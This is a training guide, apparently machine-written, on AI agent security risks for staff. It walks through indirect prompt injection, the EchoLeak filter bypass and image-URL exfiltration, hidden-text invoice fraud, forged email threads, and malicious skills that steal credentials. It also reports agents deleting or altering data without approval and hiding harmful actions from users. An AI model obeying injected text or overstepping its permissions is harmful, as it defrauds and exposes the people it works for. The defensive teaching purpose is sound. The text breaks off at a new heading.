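# Training employees on the security risks of AI agents: prompt injection, supply-chain attacks, credential leakage and data leakage

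## What AI agents do at work and where staff come in

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal a person has set. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads mail, runs a command or searches a database. Businesses use agents to write software, sort customer requests, file expenses and handle invoices. Agents need access to the company's mail, files and business systems to do this work, and anyone who gains control of an agent gains its access too. The staff who use, build and administer agents decide how much access the agents get.

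The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as, roughly, a system that uses outside tools to pursue a user's goals. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, puts more weight on autonomy. It describes systems that work from loosely specified objectives, make long-term plans and run without continuous human intervention.

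### One invoice, step by step

In this invented example, Dana works in accounts payable at a mid-sized manufacturer. Her employer has connected an AI agent to its mail, accounting and payment systems. The agent can draft a payment, but only a finance manager can release one. When a supplier, Northway Packaging, emails about an unpaid invoice, Dana asks the agent to check the invoice against the company's records and, if it matches, draft the payment.

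The software around the model, usually called the harness, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model works from at that moment. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request such as a mail search for "Northway". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next call.

| Step | Tool call | What enters the context | Who wrote that text | Access used |
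|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, Dana's request | The company, the tools' suppliers, Dana | None |
| 2 | Search mail | Northway's email and attached invoice | An outsider | Dana's mailbox |
| 3 | Look up invoice | Purchase order, amount due, bank details on file | Dana's colleagues | Dana's accounting login |
| 4 | Draft payment | Confirmation that the draft exists | The payment system | Dana's right to draft payments |

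Before the last call runs, the agent shows Dana a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. This one lists the payee, the amount and the account number. Dana approves, and the draft goes to the finance manager.

The agent chose this sequence of steps as it worked. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes or needs a person. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. If Northway's figures failed to match, Dana's agent might likewise open an old contract or a year of correspondence, so she cannot know at the start everything it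 will read.

### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot writes an answer and a person decides what to do with it, whereas Dana's agent enters a payment into a live system. In its submission to the US standards institute NIST, Anthropic (2026) wrote that an attacker who manipulates a chatbot gets a bad answer, while one who manipulates an agent gets a bad action.

The agent also reads material that strangers wrote. The model receives Northway's email as text alongside Dana's request, and according to Anthropic, the agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate content from instructions hidden inside it. An assistant that searches company documents has the same exposure. Microsoft explains that the prompt in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can include text from files and other content that Copilot finds. But an agent can also take actions.

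Microsoft's *Understand Cowork guardrails and limitations* states that Copilot Cowork, an office agent, acts as the user, under the user's sign-in, and can reach only what the user's account can reach. Microsoft's *Application card* for the same product lists Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint among its connections and adds that sensitive actions need the user's explicit approval. After years with the company, Dana has access to a lot that has nothing to do with invoices, and an agent working under Dana's sign-in would have that access too.

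Other agents have their own accounts, and the six agencies recommend that developers give each agent a separate identity with its own keys. This makes agents easier to tell apart, but an agent may then have more access than the person instructing it. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the insider does not have permission to change the logs. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

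### The parts that staff choose

Many agents get their tools through an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. At Dana's company, one such server might connect the agent to the accounting system. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. The protocol's specification requires an application to obtain the user's consent before it calls any tool, and it classes a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted. According to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce these principles, so that responsibility falls to whoever builds the application and whoever picks the servers.

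A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a type of task. In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder. The agent starts with only each skill's name and description. When a task matches, it reads the full instructions into its context and follows them, running any bundled code it needs. A skill for supplier invoices might hold the company's rules for matching an invoice to an order. An employee who installs a skill from the internet is therefore letting a stranger write part of the agent's instructions.

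For each system it enters, the agent also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity or grants access. The agencies warn that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly.

Someone must also decide when permission prompts appear. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The company acknowledges that people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, and for coding work it offers a mode that presents the whole plan for approval before the agent acts.

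All these choices apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving a person or agent only the access the task needs. Anthropic applies it within a single tool, where an agent that reads email can be limited to certain messages and one that makes payments can be limited to certain recipients. IBM's *A guide to agentic AI security* adds a time limit, so that the agent holds credentials only when it needs them. Dana's agent, for example, could read only mail from known suppliers, open invoices but not payroll, and draft payments only to bank accounts already on file.

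According to the Frontier Model Forum, a rough test for when such limits matter most is whether an agent has what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions and leak private data. One proposed remedy is to deny every agent at least one of the three, but this makes agents less useful. If Dana's agent could read mail only from suppliers on file, it would miss the first invoice from a new supplier.

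### Where the four threats enter

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. At Dana's company, it would arrive at step 2, in Northway's email or a forged one. This is *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker plants the text in content the agent reads instead of addressing the agent directly.

A supply-chain attack comes through a component or supplier the victim trusts, such as a software package, skill or connected service. It could enter before Dana gives the agent any instructions, when a colleague installs the invoice skill or connects the accounting server. It could also enter months later. Anthropic points out that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after the customer has approved it.

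Credential leakage means a password, key or token reaches someone who should not have it. If the colleague who set up the payment tool pasted its key into the skill's instructions, the key would enter the context every time the agent loaded the skill, and anyone with a copy of the skill would also have the key.

Data leakage occurs when confidential information reaches a person or system not entitled to it, with or without an attacker. Dana's agent might quote a rival supplier's prices from the same folder when it answers Northway's query. Or Dana might grow impatient with the approved agent and upload the supplier file to a personal AI account. This would be an example of shadow AI, the use of AI tools or accounts for work without the employer's approval.

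One incident can involve several of these. The agencies describe a procurement agent much like Dana's, with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. No alert fires, and the audit logs look legitimate, because a trusted agent carried out every action. The attacker gets in through a supply-chain weakness, and the agent's excess access makes the fraud possible.

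### Attacks and accidents

An accident differs from an attack in that nobody intends the harm, which the agent causes while pursuing what its user asked for. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Its user wanted a place in a class and had not approved either step.

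Anthropic gives examples of office agents that stayed within their permissions. One, told to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person, deletes everything in either group, when the user meant only the messages in both. Another has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budgets and offer letters in shared storage. Anthropic argues that the standard US definition of a security incident, which depends on action "without lawful authority", fits such cases badly, and a company that uses the definition in its own reporting rules may never hear of them.

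Dana often cannot tell an attack from a mistake by the agent. If a draft payment shows an account number that differs from the one on file, a hidden instruction may have put it there, or the agent may have misread a scanned invoice. She sees the same mismatch either way, so she has the same reason to stop and report it.

### Three staff roles

Agent users are the staff who give agents work. Dana, as one of them, decides whether a task suits an agent, which files to give it, whether to approve the draft, and whether to report anything odd. When she checks the account number the software displays, she can use information the software doesn't have, such as what Northway's owner told her last week about a change of bank.

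Agent builders develop or configure agents. They choose the tools, write the standing instructions, select skills and MCP servers, and set the points where the agent must stop for human approval. The six agencies say that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs that approval, and should not delegate the decision to the agent.

Agent administrators decide who may use an agent, which accounts it may use, and when to widen or reduce its access. Some products give them direct controls. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes one that lets enterprise administrators set which outside services staff may connect. Administrators also decide which uses are acceptable. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and an agent that drafts payments based on incoming email is hard to reconcile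 with that advice, even if the drafts then go to a finance manager.

A person's role depends on the decision they are making rather than on their job title. When Dana installs a skill she found online, she is acting as a builder, probably without a builder's training.

### How developer, company and user divide the responsibility

The Frontier Model Forum treats agent security as a shared responsibility. Model developers should anticipate how customers will use their models, assess the general risks and keep working on defences against prompt injection. Deployers, who serve the agent to its users, can run it in a closed-off environment, apply least privilege, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs for investigations. Suppliers of tools and harnesses also share the responsibility, as do the websites and merchants that agents deal with. Users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions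 to grant or revoke. The Forum notes that the potential damage grows with the trust users place in the agent.

Within a company, the Forum's category of users needs to be divided. The Forum's user acquires an agent and sets its scope, but Dana did neither. Her employer is the deployer, and its administrators and builders make most of the choices that the Forum assigns to users. Dana still makes the choices about her own tasks and approvals.

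There is a sound technical reason for shared responsibility, though the idea also suits the companies that sell models, which the Forum represents. Anthropic argues that a successful injection does far less harm when the model runs in a confined environment with narrow tools than when the same model has broad file access and stored credentials. The developer can make such failures rarer, but how much harm each one does depends largely on the deploying company.

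Sharing responsibility can also leave nobody accountable. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, tries to prevent this by naming exactly one accountable party for each component. In its example, a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for isolating customers from one another. The application developer is accountable for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation deploying the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having an incident procedure ready.

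CoSAI asks much less of people who only use the system. It expects them to follow the usage policy, report anomalies and enter as little data as possible. Under that division, Dana would not be accountable for a successful injection, though she might be the first to notice it. Singapore's government also treats training as one measure among several. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a release from its digital ministry (MDDI), announces a framework that combines user education and transparency with limits on agents' powers, human approval at significant checkpoints, and technical controls.

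## How prompt injection works

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Most business software keeps instructions separate from data. When Dana's accounting system stores a supplier's name, the name goes into a field that the system never runs as a command. A language model has no such field. Its whole context, including Northway's email, is one sequence of text. Labels mark where each part came from, but the labels are text too. Developers train models to give a user's request more weight than a retrieved email, which makes a model less likely to obey the email but doesn't rule it out.

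A complete barrier would also make agents much less useful, because people want them to act on what they read. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an employee who emails to ask for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignored every such claim would be safe from forged approvals but would also ignore genuine ones.

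In direct injection, the attacker types to the model, as a stranger might do with a customer-service chatbot. Indirect injection doesn't require that access, so anyone who can email Dana or publish a web page her agent might open can try it. Indirect injection also appears harder to defend against. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against direct injection, but attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content.

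### An indirect attack, step by step

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a test scenario that would fit Dana's office well. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and one message in the inbox is a fake marketing email with an instruction inside it. With Dana as the user, the attack would run like this:

| Step | What happens | What Dana sees |
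|---|---|---|
| Planting | The attacker sends the fake marketing email | One more advertisement, if she opens it |
| Retrieval | The agent searches the inbox, and the advertisement enters the context with the other mail | Nothing |
| Takeover | The model treats the attacker's instruction as part of its task | Nothing |
| Tool call | The agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read | At most, a line in an activity log |
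| Report | The agent summarises the inbox and leaves out the deadline | A normal-looking summary |

The attacker used the agent's existing permission to mark emails as read, without breaking into any system. The agent probably marks emails as read many times a day, so the log entry would look routine. Dana would learn of the attack when she missed the deadline, and she might well blame herself.

An injected instruction affects the model only while it is in the context and does not alter the model itself, so a new task normally starts without it. An agent that saves notes between sessions is an exception, because it may copy the attacker's text into its notes and read it again in a later session.

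### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in an office product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security, who discovered the flaw, built an attack that needed only one email from an outside address.

Microsoft had a filter to catch injections before they reached the model. The team got past it by wording the email's instructions as if they were for the human recipient, with no mention of AI. The attack also depended on Copilot retrieving the email. To make this more likely, the team wrote a long email covering many everyday office topics, such as staff onboarding and leave. An employee's question on any of these could bring the email into the context alongside the company's own files.

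Once there, the email's instructions led the model to find the most sensitive information in the context and put it in the web address of an image. Browsers load images automatically and send the full address to the server, so the secret would leave the company as soon as Copilot displayed its answer. Microsoft had two more safeguards, one that removed links to outside sites and another that restricted which sites could supply images. The team found a link format that the first safeguard missed, and a permitted Microsoft Teams address that would forward the request to an outside server.

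Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted a careful reader, so the email also included an instruction never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons.

Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no user behaviour or administrator setting could have prevented the attack. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, without clicking a link or opening the email. Aim Security sells protection against such attacks and had reason to play up the flaw, but Microsoft also rated it critical. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, as Information Security Buzz reported, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft also confirmed that no customers had been affected. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), recommends that developers isolate content of different origins within the prompt, improve their filters, and limit what the model's output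 can do.

### Attacks by criminals in 2026

Criminals have since begun to use prompt injection, at first mostly against security software. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections they had seen in real attacks were attempts to make AI security tools pass a malicious email as harmless. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use against agents.

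*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fraudulent emails that the security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. They carried invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a cybersecurity company and mostly went to financial controllers, whose work is close to Dana's. To deceive the controllers, the senders posed as the target company's own founders or chief executives, offered a discount that was about to expire, and included an invented chain of earlier replies. They also added an instruction for any AI agent that might summarise or act on the email. The instruction was in white text one pixel high, written in special characters that screens do not display, so a controller reading the email would not see it.

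Microsoft (2026) observed the same kind of invisible characters in another campaign, a high-volume phishing operation. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda also found emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants.

Web pages can also carry injected instructions. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake documentation site for a software library. Criminals filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence fee as the routine fix for an error and included a payment link. Zscaler built a test agent that could browse and pay, set no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

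It is unclear whether the scam has ever worked outside a test. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for. Amit Banker, who directs security research at Zscaler, told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate, since small payments avoid fraud alerts and fit within the spending limits companies set for agents. If so, a spending limit would limit the size of each fraudulent payment but not prevent it.

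Zscaler also tested a site that imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. When the testers supplied the official DeBank site for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake one. Without the official site, one model accepted the fake when it read the page alongside other web sources, and another did so when it read the page alone. Employees can make an agent harder to fool by giving it the correct address.

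### A public competition against 13 models

Reports of real attacks show what criminals try, but not how often they succeed, because nobody counts the failed attempts. Dziemian and colleagues measured a success rate in a public competition to attack AI agents. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with help from several large AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded.

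In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. The participant could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to cause. A program checked whether the agent took the action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked the agent's final reply, and the attack counted as successful only if the reply gave no sign of it.

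| Setting | Scenarios | What the agent works with | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 18 | Shopping, health, finance and home systems, through tools | 4.82% |
| Computer use | 8 | Screens, through screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | Software projects, through commands and edits | 2.51% |

The differences between models were larger. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. General ability explained little of this difference. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard science test, but its rate was 4.8%. The developer's training methods seem to matter more. Every model failed sometimes, and even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

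Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind, because real attackers rarely see the conversation they are attacking and the organisers had asked for extra filters to be off. But the rates also count every clumsy first try. A polished attack succeeds much more often than average, and criminals who copy one start from that higher rate. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. One template, with only small edits, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

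The competition also gives the best available measure of how often a user would be unaware of a harmful action. The share of the agents' harmful actions that also passed the check on the final reply ranged from about 24% for Opus 4.5 to about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of all attempts, judged or not, and roughly half of those actions passed the check, which gives its 8.5%. Not all of the remaining harmful actions came with a warning, because in some scenarios the check covered more than concealment. Still, with Gemini, the worst model, a user who relied on the final reply would have missed at least half of the successful manipulations.

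### Results on newer models

The competition tested models from 2025, and later ones have done better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. The test used the versions available on 17 July 2026. Both agents have a mode in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex. Auto mode also scans tool outputs for signs of injection.

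Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as data theft or financial fraud.

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Latest Claude models, without the added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
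| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds for these models. The 0.09% probably represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, which matches three models at 720 attempts each. At that rate, a model with no added safeguards would resist all 720 attempts about half the time by luck. Most of the resistance measured in the test must therefore come from the models' training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, however, the automated review cut the attack success rate by more than two thirds.

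The comparison between the two companies has limits. Anthropic paid for the test. The evaluators tuned the attacks against an older Claude model and, unlike a determined attacker, did not adapt them to the newer ones. They left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary by a software developer who follows the subject, asks for more independent confirmation. Later that month, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported a researcher's claim to have defeated auto mode in about 80% of runs. He then agreed with a reader that the agent had never followed an attacker's instructions, so this was not a classic prompt injection.

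Other results show the same trend, but success rates depend heavily on the setting. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet on an external benchmark by Gray Swan. VentureBeat reported that no attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A company that reads "0%" in a supplier's document should check what kind of work the figure covers.

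Coding agents can also fail badly when the hostile text is the task itself. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment by Singh, Yang and Chen. They wrote malicious requests as issues, the notes people use to report bugs or ask for changes to software, and gave them to three coding agents. Across the three agents, 66.5% of the requests got past every guardrail. An agent that works through an issue tracker is supposed to carry out the requests in the issues, so it has no separate, trustworthy request from a user to compare them with.

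### What repeated exposure does to a low rate

An agent that handles mail all year may meet many attacks, so a low rate for one attempt can still add up. If each hostile input succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the 0.09% that Trajectory Labs measured for Claude models without added safeguards, 1,000 hostile inputs give 1 − 0.9991^1000, or about 59%.

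| Success rate per hostile input | 10 inputs | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 5.83% | 45% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

Here *n* counts only hostile inputs. If one email in a thousand contained an injection, Dana's agent would have to read about a million emails to encounter 1,000 injections. A large company's agents could together read that many, but one clerk's agent probably would not.

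The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent, meaning that the result of one attack does not change the chance that the next will succeed. Real attacks are not independent, so the formula can be far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rate of strong attacks on that model as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. From 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten, which is fairly close, and 99% for a hundred, which is much too high. This is probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others almost impossible, so failures are concentrated in the hard ones.

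So 59% is probably an overestimate if the 0.09% is right. But the 0.09% may itself be far off, since it seems to rest on two successes, and attackers who adapt to a model will succeed more often than those who don't. The average number of successes is *n* times *p*, or 0.9 in this example, whether or not the attempts are independent. If one email template works against every agent, those successes may arrive together, with hundreds of agents failing on the same morning after a long quiet period.

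### Whether agents will always be open to injection

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in May 2026 that developers may never completely train away prompt injection, although falling rates suggest they eventually might. In their view, the most dangerous future injections will contain false facts instead of suspicious commands. If those facts were true, the attacker's request would be proper.

In the main experiment, a user asked an email assistant only for a summary, and an attack succeeded if the assistant sent an email. Ordinary emails that claimed some authority for a reply succeeded in 0.67% of cases. Another model then wrote the emails and revised them based on the assistant's responses, with up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs. This method succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread, which the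 assistant then treated as the user's permission. The same emails also worked on other companies' models, at rates from 63.3% for GPT-5.4 to 92.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Filters did not help much with emails that falsely claim authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two widely available injection detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authority that the sender did not have. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They look for the wording of an attack, but the emails with false claims read like normal office mail.

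Criminals already use forged email threads, as in the October invoice fraud. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that such a thread had fooled an AI summariser.

An agent might receive an email with a new account number for Northway, a supplier. The email could come from Northway, which really has changed banks, or from a criminal. If the agent has the same information in both cases, it must act on the email with the same probability, *q*, in both. It then falls for the fraud with probability *q* and refuses the honest supplier with probability 1 − *q*. These two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other, however capable the model is.

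This proof holds only when the agent cannot tell the two situations apart, and the researchers do not claim that such a pair always exists. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can check. If a colleague phones Northway on the number already on file, the two situations no longer look the same. Human clerks face the same problem with forged invoices, and companies have used call-backs and second signatures to deal with it for decades.

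The falling success rates do not refute the argument, because most of them come from attacks that stay fixed while the models improve. In the email experiment, attacks on the same assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time with fixed emails and almost 97% of the time with adapted ones. However, sending an unrequested reply is a minor violation, and a model might resist much more strongly if the forged permission were for a large payment. The experiment also used older models than the July test did, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the newer ones. Most likely, crude injections will keep getting rarer, while false but plausible claims will remain a problem wherever the agent cannot check them. A company's choice of checks is therefore at least as important as its choice of model.

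### What employees cannot see and what they can do

Employees cannot detect most injections by looking. They cannot see text that an attacker has made invisible, and they may not know which documents the agent read, because an attack can keep its source out of the answer, as EchoLeak did. They also cannot rely on the agent's final report. Most agents log their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Training that claims to teach staff to "spot the injection" would therefore promise too much, and an employee whose agent follows a hidden instruction has not necessarily been careless. Approving each action is only a partial safeguard, since people miss much of what they are asked to approve.

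Employees have the most control over the task they set. If Dana attaches one invoice and asks her agent to check it, the agent reads far less text that could be hostile than if she asks it to "deal with my inbox". If she also needs a summary of confidential contracts, she can make that a separate task in a new session, so that a stranger's email and the contracts are never in the context together. This works only if the agent cannot search the contracts on its own during the first task, and in many products an administrator has to set that restriction.

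Telling the agent what it must not do also helps. In another experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a colleague's email contained one request the agent was allowed to fulfil and another that required it to write to an outsider. With no stated limit, GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both rates fell to zero when the user had said that external messages needed sign-off, while the rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%. The experiment did not include an attacker, so a stated limit may be less effective against forged permission. A technical block on external messages is a stronger safeguard where the product offers one.

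While the agent works, the most useful warning sign is an action nobody asked for. If Dana asked it to check an invoice, it has no reason to add a recipient, buy something, change a setting or search personnel files. There may be a harmless explanation, but Dana should not rely on the agent to provide it, because a manipulated agent can produce a plausible excuse. She can check the source herself instead, and she should do so whenever a mistake would be costly, as with a contract deadline or a change of bank account, even if the agent's report seems fine.

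If something looks wrong, Dana should stop the agent, refuse any action still waiting for approval, and report it to the security team. The report should include what she asked for, what the agent did and roughly when. She should leave the suspicious email where it is so that specialists can examine the hidden text. She should report the problem quickly, even if she is unsure, because the same email may be in her colleagues' inboxes and their agents may not have read it yet.

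## Supply-chain attacks through tools, skills and software packages

### What a company takes from others

Dana's colleagues chose the invoice skill and the accounting server, but outsiders can often still change them. The same is true of the other parts of an agent that come from outside the company.

| Part | Who can change it | What a malicious version can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer that hosts it, or whoever supplied the file if the company runs its own copy | Choose harmful tool calls within the agent's access |
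| Agent software | Its supplier, and anyone who takes over the supplier's release system | Use all of the agent's access and skip permission prompts |
| MCP server | Its operator or author | Put text into the context and keep whatever the agent sends it; run code on an employee's computer if installed there |
| Skill | Its author, and anyone who takes over the author's account | Give the agent instructions and run code with the employee's access |
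| Software package | Its maintainers, and anyone who steals their publishing credentials | Run code on every machine that installs it |
| Instruction file in a code repository | Anyone whose changes the project accepts, and often the agent itself | Steer every later session in that repository |

A software package is a bundle of code that other programs use. Developers download packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript. Most packages need other packages, called dependencies, so a company that installs one agent framework also installs code from suppliers it has never heard of.

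Malicious instructions work only if the model follows them, so a model trained to resist prompt injection in emails may also resist them. But malicious code runs regardless of what the model would have decided, so the low success rates that developers report for prompt injection don't measure how well a company would withstand a malicious package.

Most staff are less familiar with instruction files, which coding agents read to learn a project's rules. These files look harmless because they are plain text. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises developers to review changes to them as strictly as changes to the automated build system. Configuration files can be just as dangerous. On 5 June 2026, an attacker used a contributor's account to add some to a Microsoft project on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to the security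 company StepSecurity, the files were set to run code when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in an automated sweep.

### A malicious skill or MCP server

Suppose Dana wants her agent to read scanned invoices and finds a free skill for this in a public registry. An attack might go as follows:

1. The attacker publishes the skill with a harmless description, perhaps under a well-known company's name.
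2. Dana installs it, and nothing unusual happens.
3. She gives the agent a scanned invoice. The agent loads the skill's instructions, which require it to install a helper program first.
4. The helper program copies the passwords and keys on her computer to the attacker's server.
5. The agent reads the invoice correctly, so Dana has no reason to suspect the skill.

Fake helper programs are by far the most common method. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public skill registry, and found that 607 (86.3%) required the user or the agent to install something first. Some legitimate skills also need helper programs, so the requirement is a reason to ask for a review but doesn't prove an attack.

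A malicious MCP server may be able to steal Dana's data without running anything on her computer. If it has a tool that extracts the total from an invoice, the agent sends it the whole invoice, and the server's operator can keep a copy.

### How many skills are malicious

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most careful count in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries. They searched the code for suspicious patterns and had a language model check the written instructions, which left 4,287 candidates.

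They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed each one and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries later removed all 157.

One confirmed malicious skill was a calculator that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Another sent mail normally but secretly copied every message to the attacker. A single attacker who imitated known brands produced 54.1% of the malicious skills. About 84% of the harmful elements were in the skills' written instructions, so a reviewer who read only the code would have missed most of them.

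The true number is higher than 157. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of 413 candidates that had passed the test and judged 1.9% of them to be attacks it had missed. At that rate, the test missed about 80 attacks among all the candidates that passed. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that had stayed dormant during the test, and the study did not establish how much of it was malicious. The 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern were never run.

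Other counts differ widely. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills among about 150,000. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report that one campaign planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry. Both figures can be right, because the second implies a registry of only about 4,000 skills, which one group could flood. *Technical Report* (2026), an analysis of ClawHub, found attackers republishing one skill under new names and new authors.

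The chance that an employee will install a malicious skill depends on what people download, so none of these percentages measures it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had 1.7 million downloads. Download counts overstate the number of victims, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly.

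Staff should not rely on a registry's own checks. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claim to screen for them. Companies can run their own scanners, but they have to accept either more missed attacks or more false alarms. In the *MalSkillBench* tests, Snyk Agent Scan caught 28.7% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 82 harmless ones. Sentry Skill Scanner caught 98.4% but wrongly flagged 937, so a company using it needs someone with time to check the alarms.

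### Hidden instructions in a tool's description

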